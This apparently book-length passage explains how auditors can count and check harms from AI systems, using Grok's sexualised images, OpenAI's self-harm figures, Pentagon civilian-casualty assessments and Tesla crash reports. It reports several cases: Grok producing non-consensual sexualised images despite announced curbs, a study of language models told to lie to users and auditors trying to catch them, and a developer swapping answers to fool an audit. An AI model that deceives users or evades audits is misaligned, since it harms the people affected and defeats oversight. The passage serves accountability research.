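Applying the same formula to the public databases of AI incidents would give a total that is far too low. The databases share many news sources, so an incident that makes headlines tends to appear in all of them. Suppose two databases contain 400 and 300 cases of harm by chatbots and share 240. The formula gives a total of 500, of which the databases already hold 460, so an auditor might conclude that only 40 cases were missing.

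At best, that figure covers harms that could have reached the press. It leaves out cases like the refused shopkeeper's, where the person never learns of the harm.

Lists from very different sources can produce the opposite error. The 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected from posts on X barely overlap with the AI Incident Database. If a list of 700 incidents shared ten with a list of 1,400, the formula would give a total of 98,000. Most of that total would be an artifact of the lists' different inclusion rules. For example, an incident in which an agent ignores an order to stop may qualify for one list but not the other.

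Matching records across databases is also harder for AI incidents than for deaths. A dead person usually has a name and often an identity number. But if a faulty update leads an assistant to mislead 10,000 customers, one database may record a single incident and another five. Duplicate entries, like those in the OECD's monitor, make matching even harder.

Unreported incidents can reverse a comparison between systems. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends calculating how far the missing cases could change a result. Suppose a database holds 75 incidents from fully automated systems and 25 from an equal number of systems with human review. Full automation looks three times as dangerous. If another 100 incidents went unreported, the true ratio of fully automated to human-reviewed incidents could be anywhere from 0.6 (75 to 125) to 7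 (175 to 25). The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how many incidents go unreported.

### Lists that would help

A useful second list would record harm without waiting for a journalist. Several candidates exist, though each has gaps.

| List | What it could add | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Financial losses and injuries that never made the news | People and firms without cover |
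| Complaints to companies and regulators | Harm that users noticed and blamed on the system | People who never realised what had happened |
| Hospital records | Physical injuries and self-harm | Staff may not ask whether an AI system played a part |
| Company logs | What the system did, including harm nobody noticed | The company controls them, and someone has to recognise the harm |

These lists aren't automatically independent either. A lawyer may file a complaint and an insurance claim for the same client, and a newspaper story may prompt hundreds of complaints. Hospital records and company logs are probably the most independent pair, but matching them would require patients' identities, which hospitals have good reason to protect.

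A random sample avoids much of this difficulty. Take the bank that accepts its assistant misled 40 customers, and suppose the assistant has served 50,000. An auditor picks 5,000 of them at random, reads their conversations and finds 30 who were misled, including four of the bank's 40. The sample covers a tenth of the customers, so scaling up gives an estimate of 300 misled customers. Capture-recapture also gives 300 (40 × 30 / 4). The independence assumption is safe here because the auditor chose the sample at random, so being on the bank's list could not affect a customer's chance of being picked. With only 30 cases, the true number could reasonably lie between about 200 and 430, but the bank's figure of 40 is clearly too low.

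Random samples are much less useful for very rare harms. If the auditor found no conversation in the sample in which the assistant had encouraged self-harm, up to about 30 such cases could still exist among the 50,000 customers. Complaints and hospital records would be a better place to start looking for these. An auditor without access to the logs could survey a random sample of users, as interviewers did in Gaza, but would only learn of harm that people had noticed.

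The auditor must also check that the log is complete, and can use outside lists to do so. If 40 customers have complained to a regulator and the log contains conversations with only 30 of them, the log may be missing about a quarter of all conversations. Khan and Gopal checked the Coalition's strike log in much the same way, starting with places they already knew bombs had hit.

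## Testing a running AI system from outside

An auditor who cannot see the logs can still use the system and put the same question to it hundreds of times. Repetition matters because the answers vary. If a system gives a harmful reply with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the chance of seeing at least one harmful reply in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor who gets 100 harmless replies from a system can't rule out a rare fault. A harmful reply that comes up once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 attempts, and the auditor would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Seeing it once is enough to prove that the system can produce it.

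If a system works in public, outsiders can also collect what it produces for other people. Researchers and reporters used both methods on Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Counting Grok's images

Grok has an account on the social network X, which xAI owns. Late in December 2025, users began asking the account to alter photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times story by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine.

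The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995, or 65%, as sexualised. It multiplied that share by the total number of images Grok posted in the period, about 4.6 million, to estimate that 3,002,712 were sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images that seemed to show children, from which CCDH estimated a total of 23,338 in the same way, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

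Both totals look more exact than they are. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 2.97 to 3.03 million for the first total. The range for images of children is proportionally much wider, about 19,000 to 28,000, because that estimate is based on only 101 cases.

Misclassification could matter more. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95% for its tool, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. If that score held across the sample, the true total would be about 2.7 million if every error was a false alarm and about 3.3 million if every error was a miss. The two kinds of error probably partly cancel out.

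The definition is also a problem. CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in swimwear, underwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and fluids. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it did not examine the prompts, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. The three million is therefore a count of sexualised images, an unknown share of which showed no real person or showed someone who had consented.

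The other outside counts used different definitions and periods.

| Count | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3 million |
| The New York Times | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |

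AI Forensics, a European research group, published its count in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Bouchaud used a Google model to classify the images and reported that a manual check of 100 had confirmed the shares. A check that small can only confirm a share to within about ten percentage points. Bouchaud also warned against generalising beyond the images collected.

A fourth count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, compared with about 200,000 in the Times' estimate and about 270,000 in CCDH's. Given their different definitions, the estimates are close enough to settle the scale of the problem, and none required X's records. CCDH took a legal risk, however,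 since Musk had sued it in 2023 over earlier research that used data from X.

### X's restrictions and the retests

On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The next week, X announced that nobody could prompt the account any longer for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The announcement did not cover Grok's separate app and website, so testing those could not show that it was false.

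X had clearly changed something. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, around the time of the wider announcement or just before it. The limit to paying users would reduce the number of images but not obviously this share, so X may have tightened Grok's safeguards before announcing it.

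Nine reporters then tested the Grok chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They submitted photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person had not consented. Because they had supplied the photographs, they knew each one showed a real person, which CCDH could not tell from the images alone.

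In the first round, on 14–16 January, Grok produced a sexualised image for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. In a second round, on 27–28 January, it produced one for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carried the full results and reported that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined the same or nearly identical prompts.

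The drop from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. With so few prompts, it could easily be chance, and the companies did not say whether they had changed anything between the rounds. Some of the apparent refusals may not have been refusals. Across both rounds, Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times but described the request as inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it did not respond, returned a generic error or produced a picture of someone else. Counting every failure as a successful safeguard would make Grok look safer than it was.

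The reporters also found that the public account was no longer producing such images in large numbers, so their results did not contradict X's announcement, but they did show that the same company still offered the function elsewhere.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, tested Grok's public account itself. They created ten accounts, which visited Grok's replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about two million public conversations this way, including 51,477 in which Grok had generated an image.

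An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and one person reviewed them all. The reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations the model could analyse, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. The reviewer could not verify consent, but users presented themselves as the person in the picture in only 57 of the 1,526. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

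These cases refute X's claim. About 80 of them involved swapping someone's clothes for swimwear, the example X had given. One verified case would have shown that the block was incomplete, but only a systematic sample could show that failures continued throughout the five weeks.

CCDH counted every image of a person in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person, so the difference between 65% and 3% does not measure a fall in sexualised images. AI Forensics' two measurements are a better guide to the change in January. The 3% may also be too low, because 1,436 conversations had images that the model could not retrieve, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. If all of these were abusive, the share would rise to 5.8%.

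### A developer's safety figures

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on 3 October 2025 and published figures on its replies to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and the other two from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The last three percentages follow from the pass rates OpenAI published.

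| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate in real ChatGPT traffic | Earlier GPT-5 | 65% |
| Clinicians' ratings of replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 52% |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | Earlier GPT-5 | 61% (from 23% of replies to 9%) |
| Automated test on suicidal intent | Earlier GPT-5 | 47% (from 12.6% to 6.7%) |
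| Automated test on instructions for self-harm | Earlier GPT-5 | 44% (from 19.5% to 11%) |

All five measures improved, but OpenAI defined a desired reply for all of them. It also chose hard cases for its tests, so their failure rates do not describe ordinary use. For real traffic, it published only the relative reduction in undesired replies. A 65% reduction could mean a drop from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and the number of people affected would be very different. Even the clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

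Later outside tests gave mixed results. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found that GPT-5 did best of four models and that 91.9% of its replies in simulated suicide scenarios improved the situation. The other three models came from other developers, so the comparison does not test whether OpenAI's models had improved.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared generations of OpenAI's models. In mental health conversations, scores for detecting a crisis rose from 8.03 out of 10 for GPT-4o to 8.95 for GPT-5-mini, while scores for the safety of the advice fell from 9.79 to 9.28. OpenAI's figures are for its default model, which is larger than GPT-5-mini.

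*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reran a set of prompts about suicide and self-harm that CCDH had used earlier. GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 12% of them, GPT-5.1 to 44% and GPT-5.2 to 29%. Slingshot AI partly funded the work, and its own product, Ash, gave harmful replies to 0.4%. The funding is a good reason to be wary of the comparison with Ash, but less of a reason to doubt the differences between OpenAI's models, since Slingshot had no obvious interest in which of them did worst.

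The most detailed test, in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a test's results depend on when it stops. In September 2026, the team ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots, using each of 15 opening messages about suicidal thoughts ten times. The simulated user turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

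Every chatbot suggested outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations it did so in the first reply. A test of only the first reply would have rated all 17 chatbots about equally. But the average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped suggesting help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of five chatbots, and the newer version stopped sooner in every pair. In both OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half.

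Giving up on the referral sooner may not be worse. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. Nepal and colleagues accept that nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be.

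None of these outside tests measured the same thing as OpenAI. They used different conversations and different definitions of a bad reply, and some covered models that did not exist in October 2025. They may also have tested a different product. Nepal and colleagues reached the models through an application programming interface (API), which is meant for software developers, and gave them no standing instructions. OpenAI's reported improvements included routing sensitive conversations to safer models, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found no indication that this routing operates through the API. Tests through the API could therefore find faults that ChatGPT users no longer encounter.

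The 65% figure has been neither confirmed nor refuted. To check it, an auditor would need random samples of real conversations from before and after the update, and clinicians to grade them without knowing which were which. The outside tests do show that a newer model can be worse in some respects, so a developer's figures for one version should not reassure anyone about the next.

### When deeper access helps

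The Grok and ChatGPT tests needed only black-box access. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with simulated auditors suggests when an auditor would benefit from seeing inside a model. Each auditor was a small neural network trained on examples labelled with the right answer, and the researchers measured its computing power by its size. They ran each combination of access, queries and computing power 64 times.

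Auditors with the least access saw only the model's answer. The next level added the model's raw scores or word probabilities, and deeper levels added the activity of its internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output. For the second and third tasks below, the researchers scored the auditors on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

| Audit task | Models audited | Most useful resource | Gain from deeper access |
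|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and computing power | Error fell by 0.01–0.03 |
| Detect an answer that belongs to another input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access | Average score rose from 0.5 to about 0.69 |
| Detect a model's lies | Four language models | Access to the layer nearest the output | Score rose by 0.13 with that layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further one |

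For the fairness task, the auditor had to estimate this gap:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |

The outputs already contain this information, and more queries give better averages. With a reasonably large network, increasing the number of queries from four to 100 reduced the error by 0.04–0.10, several times the gain from deeper access. An outsider who wants to know whether a lending model treats two groups differently should therefore probably ask for more queries before asking to see inside the model.

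To manipulate the audit, the developer substituted the answer to a similar question, chosen so that the prediction flipped. Auditors who saw only the final yes or no detected this no better than by guessing, however many queries or however much computing power they had. Access to the layer nearest the input helped, probably because that layer still carried information about which question the model had received. Even with the deepest access, auditors had an average score of about 0.69, which means they made many mistakes.

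The third task concerned lies told by the model rather than by its developer. The language models, which had between 24 and 72 billion parameters, were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple true-or-false statements. An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Shallow access provided most of the benefit for three of the models, but deeper layers continued to add useful information for the fourth, Mistral.

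These lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. More access sometimes made this worse, perhaps because the auditor learned details specific to the first kind of lie. An auditor investigating a real incident will rarely know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

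The doubt about small models applies mainly to the first two tasks, whose classifiers had five inputs and artificial data. The language models were much more realistic, but their lies came from a benchmark. The simulated auditors had the right answers for thousands of training examples, an advantage real auditors lack. But they could not choose the next question based on the last answer, as a human auditor can.

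Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to logs, although they suggest that others could. Their results therefore cannot show whether an auditor with limited access should ask for a model's internal layers or its logs.

### What retesting cannot settle

A new test shows only what a system does for the tester now, but incident claims are usually about what it did for earlier users. Grok was unusual because its account posted in public, but even that evidence soon became harder to find. Engadget reported that by 15 January only 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. None of the counts included images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

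Counting outputs also does not show how many people they affected. One woman may appear in hundreds of images and an invented person in thousands, so three million images do not mean three million victims. A few active users can also produce much of the total. In the sample that Fontana and colleagues studied, nine users accounted for 20% of the confirmed abuse. Counting the victims would require matching faces across images, which would itself intrude on those people's privacy.

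A failure rate from deliberate tests doesn't show how many users a fault affected. Reuters' reporters wrote prompts to find out whether Grok would comply, so nobody can get that number by multiplying their 82% by Grok's number of users. Similarly, suppose an outsider asks the bank's faulty assistant about early repayment charges 1,000 times and gets a misleading answer 60 times. At that rate, about 300 of 5,000 customers asking the question would have been misled, but only the bank knows how many asked. Customers would also have worded the question differently, and some wordings might trigger the fault much more often.

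Outside testers may also test a different version from the one that caused the harm. In OpenAI's automated test on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the August version of GPT-5 passed 27% of the time and the October version 93%. The conversations were deliberately hard, but that is still a large difference between two versions that both served as ChatGPT's default model under the same name.

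A safe reply in November would therefore be almost no evidence against a complaint from August. If the rise in harmful replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 reported in *Beyond Simulations* was real, a tester could also find a fault in the newer model and wrongly blame that fault for something that happened under the older one.

A tester can reduce the risk by recording the exact version, but developers do not always make this easy. OpenAI offered a model through its API under the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which it said "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". The name stays the same when OpenAI replaces the model, so a tester who recorded only the name could not later prove which model gave the answers.

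## What armed forces and AI companies report about themselves

OpenAI's records would show which model answered a user on a given day, much as the US military's would show which aircraft bombed a given street. Outsiders usually see only the conclusions an organisation draws from such records. The US military is unusual because journalists and researchers have obtained many of its internal files on civilian casualties and can check how it reached its conclusions.

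### How the US military assesses an allegation

McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) describe the process in detail in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*. The Pentagon commissioned the review from RAND, a research organisation, after Congress ordered an independent assessment. The researchers interviewed more than 80 people and studied a random sample from over 3,000 internal assessments and related files.

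An allegation can come from inside the military, for example from a pilot who notices a civilian in the rubble, or from relatives, journalists or a group such as Airwars. The military's civilian casualty cell first compares the date and place with records of US operations. It may close the file at this point if no US strike matches or if a partner's forces carried out the strike.

If a US strike matches, the cell opens a credibility assessment. It usually asks the unit that carried out the strike for its material, which may include strike logs, video, chat messages and a damage assessment. An official then applies the "more likely than not" standard, which the Pentagon interprets as a probability of 51%.

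The military calls an allegation that meets this standard "credible" and one that doesn't "non-credible". "Non-credible" often means only that the military found nothing in its own records, though it sounds like a judgement on the witness. A commander can also order a full investigation, which is slower and is supposed to explain why the harm happened.

### Why the military closed most files

Azmat Khan, who had earlier surveyed strike sites in Iraq with Anand Gopal, spent years obtaining these assessments through information requests and lawsuits. The New York Times published the results in December 2021, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints them. Khan received 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had previously published fewer than 20 of them.

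| Outcome | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Credible | 216 of 1,311, or about one in six |
| Closed because the allegation lacked detail, such as a specific place or a 48-hour window | About a quarter of the rest |
| Closed because no logged strike matched, or too many did | More than half of the rest |
| Closed on other grounds, such as video that showed no bodies | Under a quarter of the rest |

The military therefore never reviewed the video for most allegations. Its decision depended on finding a match in the strike logs, where Khan and Gopal had already found gaps. McNerney and colleagues learned that staff sometimes typed entries by hand, and that some members of one casualty cell could not open the classified network that held the official damage assessments. A US operator told them, "data is missing, but I can't tell you how much".

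A search can also fail because the searcher looks in the wrong place. In January 2017 people on social media reported that a strike had hit a funeral in West Mosul. An officer searched the logs for strikes near the closest cemetery, found none and closed the case. But mourners in Mosul rarely gather at a cemetery, and a picture posted with the first reports showed the entrance to a house. Khan found that the strike had killed eleven people outside the home of the man being mourned.

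An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a customer complains about a reply from a bank's assistant, and the model's developer searches its own chat service for the customer's name. It finds nothing, because the conversation ran through the bank's account and the developer's records identify only the bank. The developer could truthfully say it has no record of the conversation, but that would not be evidence against the complaint.

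These figures don't show how many of the 1,095 rejected allegations were true. Khan's team visited about three dozen sites where the military had rejected the allegation or not yet assessed it, and did not choose them at random. Some allegations were surely wrong or concerned another country's aircraft. But the military doesn't know how many it wrongly rejected either, because it closed most of these files without looking for evidence outside its own systems.

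### Site visits and interviews

Investigators can make up for gaps in the logs by visiting the site or talking to survivors. Two studies show how often US investigators did so.

| Files studied | Visited the site | Interviewed civilian witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 228 investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, 2002–2015 | 16% | 21.5% |
| 1,311 credibility assessments in Iraq and Syria, 2014–2018 | 1 file (under 0.1%) | 2 files (under 0.2%) |

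The first row comes from *In Search of Answers*, a 2020 study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, and the second comes from Khan's files. The rows cover different kinds of inquiry, so the gap between them does not measure a decline. The 228 files in the 2020 study were full investigations, many from years when the US had large ground forces nearby. Khan's files are credibility assessments, which the military introduced around 2014 to deal quickly with a growing number of outside allegations.

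The military explains the low figures by saying that investigators may be unable to reach a site in hostile territory. This is a good reason not to send a team to a town held by Islamic State, but it doesn't explain why so few investigators spoke to witnesses in other ways. The Columbia team's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*, published in Just Security, describes investigators who asked witnesses to travel to a safer place or got local partners to take photographs. Most investigators who did neither gave no reason, and their commanders accepted the findings anyway.

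The US military rarely visits bomb sites, but the exceptions show that a visit can add information. After a strike on a building in Mosul killed more than 100 civilians in March 2017, the US sent investigators to the site twice. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020) reports that neither US nor Iraqi forces had known that families were sheltering there, despite close surveillance. Investigators found the bodies on the lower floors and identified them with the help of relatives.

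Outside evidence also made the official tolls more accurate. About 37% of the allegations in Khan's files that the military accepted had come from journalists or non-governmental groups who had already investigated on the ground. In those cases, the official toll was close to theirs. In the other accepted cases, Khan found nearly twice as many dead as the military had counted.

### When no evidence counts as no harm

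McNerney and colleagues found that the military often demanded more proof than its stated standard required, especially after strikes on buildings. It tended to reject an allegation if its video showed no civilian casualties, even when it had certainly hit the building, so in effect an allegation needed positive proof from the military's own sources.

After a strike on a school near Raqqa, Syria, in March 2017, the US said it had hit an Islamic State centre with 30 fighters inside. It rejected reports of civilian deaths because it had no photograph or video to support them. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission then interviewed local people and found that civilians had been living in the school and that few of them had survived. After receiving this evidence, the military changed its assessment of the reports to "credible".

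Video is a poor way to look for bodies in a collapsed building, because a camera can't see through the roof. A study of US operations in Afghanistan in 2010 examined 21 cases in which ground investigators had found civilian casualties, and aerial video had missed them in 19. This suggests that a video showing no casualties is very weak evidence that there were none. Because the study included only cases with known casualties, it can't be used to estimate what share of such videos are wrong.

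Suppose local reports make it 60% likely that a strike on a house killed civilians, and aerial video misses such deaths nine times out of ten. If the video shows no bodies, the probability becomes:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) = 0.57

The allegation is still more likely true than not, so an assessor who applied the stated standard would accept it. The same calculation applies when an AI company rejects a complaint because its monitoring software flagged nothing. If the software catches only one in ten harmful conversations of that kind, the lack of a flag is very weak evidence against the complaint. An auditor should ask how often the software misses known cases before relying much on its results.

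Some of the video was also very short. In January 2017 a strike on a house in Mosul killed 16 civilians, by Khan's count, but the footage lasted 82 seconds and showed no civilian casualties. The military initially rejected the allegation and accepted it only in September 2020, after years of follow-up by the Times. An analyst told Khan that superiors often had the cameras pointed elsewhere when they knew they had hit a bad target. This is a single anonymous account, but if it is true, the superiors deliberately kept some evidence from being recorded.

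According to one official review, the military's own sources identified 168 of the 191 incidents that the military accepted in Iraq and Syria, or 88%. In the same review, outside reports accounted for 58% of all the casualties identified in 2015–2017. McNerney and colleagues explain that drones and pilots are good at spotting one or two people in a street or a car, but much worse at noticing a family inside a house, where a strike tends to kill more people.

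An AI company's monitoring may be similarly uneven. It might catch an abusive reply, which is visible in a single conversation, but miss a lending model's unfair refusals, which appear only when someone compares thousands of applicants.

RAND's findings are more credible because the Pentagon paid for the work and reviewed it before release. But they are not fully independent of Khan's, because Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the RAND report, was also a source for Khan. Lewis told the Times that the Pentagon had cut almost all of his analysis of the same kind of files from an earlier official study.

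### The cuts of 2025

The Pentagon had started to address several of these faults. In August 2022 it adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, which set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and provided for a single database of civilian harm records. The accompanying policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), requires the department to have ways to receive information from civil society groups and to emphasise proactive release of information in its press guidance.

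The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reviewed the results in May. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four, and the database was on schedule to open that October. But senior officials then proposed major changes to the programme. The department stopped funding the database, its steering committee stopped meeting, and many specialist staff left or moved to other jobs.

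None of the 11 objectives was complete by the September 2025 deadline. The cuts were one reason, but fifteen parts of the department had also struggled to hire qualified people, and the committee took until December 2024 to decide which office was responsible for each action. The inspector general concluded that the department may now fail to follow its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have.

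*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the administration had ended the programme, although it formally remained in place because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026. Its formal status made little difference in practice. An official at one regional command told the inspector general that the command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure that the department complied with the law, but the Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that one was needed.

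On the day the findings became public, the top US commander in the war with Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties. He said the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The lost database could have helped corroborate them. Outside investigators had already been checking such reports with satellite images and video, as Bellingcat did at Minab.

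*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the protection centre. The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and two defence officials said it was still nine in July 2026. Officials also told Turse that the nine are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

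An AI assistant could save time on translation or on matching dates and places with strike logs. But it can't interview survivors, and if it searches the same incomplete logs, it will reach the same wrong answers faster. Before relying on it, an outside reviewer would want to test it on old cases in which the military first rejected a true allegation, such as the Mosul funeral, and see how often it recommended closing them.

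### Tesla's 17 robotaxi crashes

US companies that run self-driving cars must report a crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Each report includes a short narrative of what happened, and NHTSA publishes the reports.

For most of a year, Tesla redacted the narrative description of every crash involving the robotaxis it was testing in Austin, Texas. It argued that competitors could learn from the narratives and that publishing them would cause it financial harm. Waymo, Zoox and the other operators published theirs. Outsiders could count Tesla's crashes but could not tell whether a car had driven into a wall or been hit by another driver at a red light.

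Some outsiders calculated a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis, but they had to estimate the mileage because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report it. One estimate by reporters in February 2026 was 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for the average American driver was one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash about four times as often.

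In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 of its Robotaxi crash narratives, covering July 2025 to March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarises each one.

| What happened, according to Tesla | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped | 6 |
| Another vehicle hit the Tesla while it was moving slowly | 2 |
| The automated system hit a stationary object, such as a pole or a parked truck | 5 |
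| A remote human operator drove the car into a fence or barricade | 2 |
| Other: a dog ran into the road, and a tyre burst and then touched a kerb | 2 |

Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, and the table supports this. Other road users seem to have caused eight of the 17. But Tesla was also responsible for its remote operators, so it caused at least seven, including two crashes by those operators. In both, a remote operator took over after the car got stuck or needed help, then crashed it. If an auditor left out these two crashes, the software would look better than the service as a whole.

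The narratives make the earlier comparison look too harsh on Tesla, but they don't provide a fair one. Tesla's side caused seven of the 15 crashes up to the end of January, or roughly one every 115,000 miles on the same estimated mileage. That isn't comparable to the 229,000 miles for human drivers, because the human figure includes crashes that someone else caused. People also rarely report touching a kerb at two miles an hour, which makes Tesla look worse. But every Tesla car had a safety monitor on board who may have prevented other crashes.

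Tesla reported no injuries in fifteen of the crashes, and the injuries in the others were mild. The one person who needed hospital attention was a safety monitor who felt pain after an SUV hit the car from behind. There were so few crashes that a handful more or fewer would change any rate a good deal.

Tesla wrote these accounts, and nobody has published an independent check of all 17. Checking some of them should be possible, because one crash involved a city bus that may have had cameras, and other drivers may have made insurance claims. A checker might also ask whether the Tesla's hesitant driving contributed to the collisions from behind, a possibility that Electrek raises.

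A company can leave the worst part of a crash out of its own report. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Video from the car showed the dragging, but Cruise omitted it from its report to NHTSA. The company later admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had filed a false report.

Releasing the narratives helped Tesla, so its long delay is harder to understand. The military has less to gain from openness, since its files often show more deaths than it had admitted. But the Tesla case shows why auditors can't assume that a company hides only what would embarrass it, since most of the blacked-out narratives did not describe a failure of the software.

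### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla also makes broad claims about Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance software it sells to the public, which still needs human supervision. Its executives have said that a car using the software is ten times safer than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk has shown a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal called the analysis behind such claims weak and misleading in a letter to NHTSA that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June. Both are longstanding critics of Tesla and drew heavily on a Reuters investigation.

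Critics object that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with US crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many more crashes require a tow than set off an airbag. Suppose an average driver has a tow-away crash every million miles and an airbag crash every two million. A Tesla with an airbag crash every two million miles would be average, but Tesla's method would make it look twice as safe. Federal data on airbag crashes were available.

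Tesla also compared its cars with all vehicles on US roads. Those vehicles are older on average and more often lack modern safety features, so part of the difference may come from the cars' age rather than the software.

Another problem is that Tesla counts a crash as involving its software only if the software was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Tesla's statistic would therefore leave out a crash in which the car drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting it, though NHTSA's rule would cover it.

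Tesla's figures also depend on data that the car sends to the company. If a crash destroys the transmitter, the car may send nothing, and the senators say this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage and poor mobile coverage can prevent it from capturing some events. The military has a very similar problem with missing video. The worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing, and the statistics don't distinguish a missing crash from a safe journey.

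All four choices make Tesla look safer, but the senators do not calculate by how much, so their letter does not show that the software is more dangerous than a human driver. An auditor would need Tesla's mileage by road type and a comparison with similar new cars to settle that. NHTSA does not collect mileage, and it describes its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. The reports also exclude near misses, including some in which cars almost hit children, according to former Tesla workers who had watched the footage.

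The senators also complained that Tesla still redacts details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving. They cite a November 2025 article that predates the robotaxi release, but that release covered only the 17 robotaxi crashes, so it would not have resolved a complaint about the software in customers' cars.

### What the law makes AI companies report

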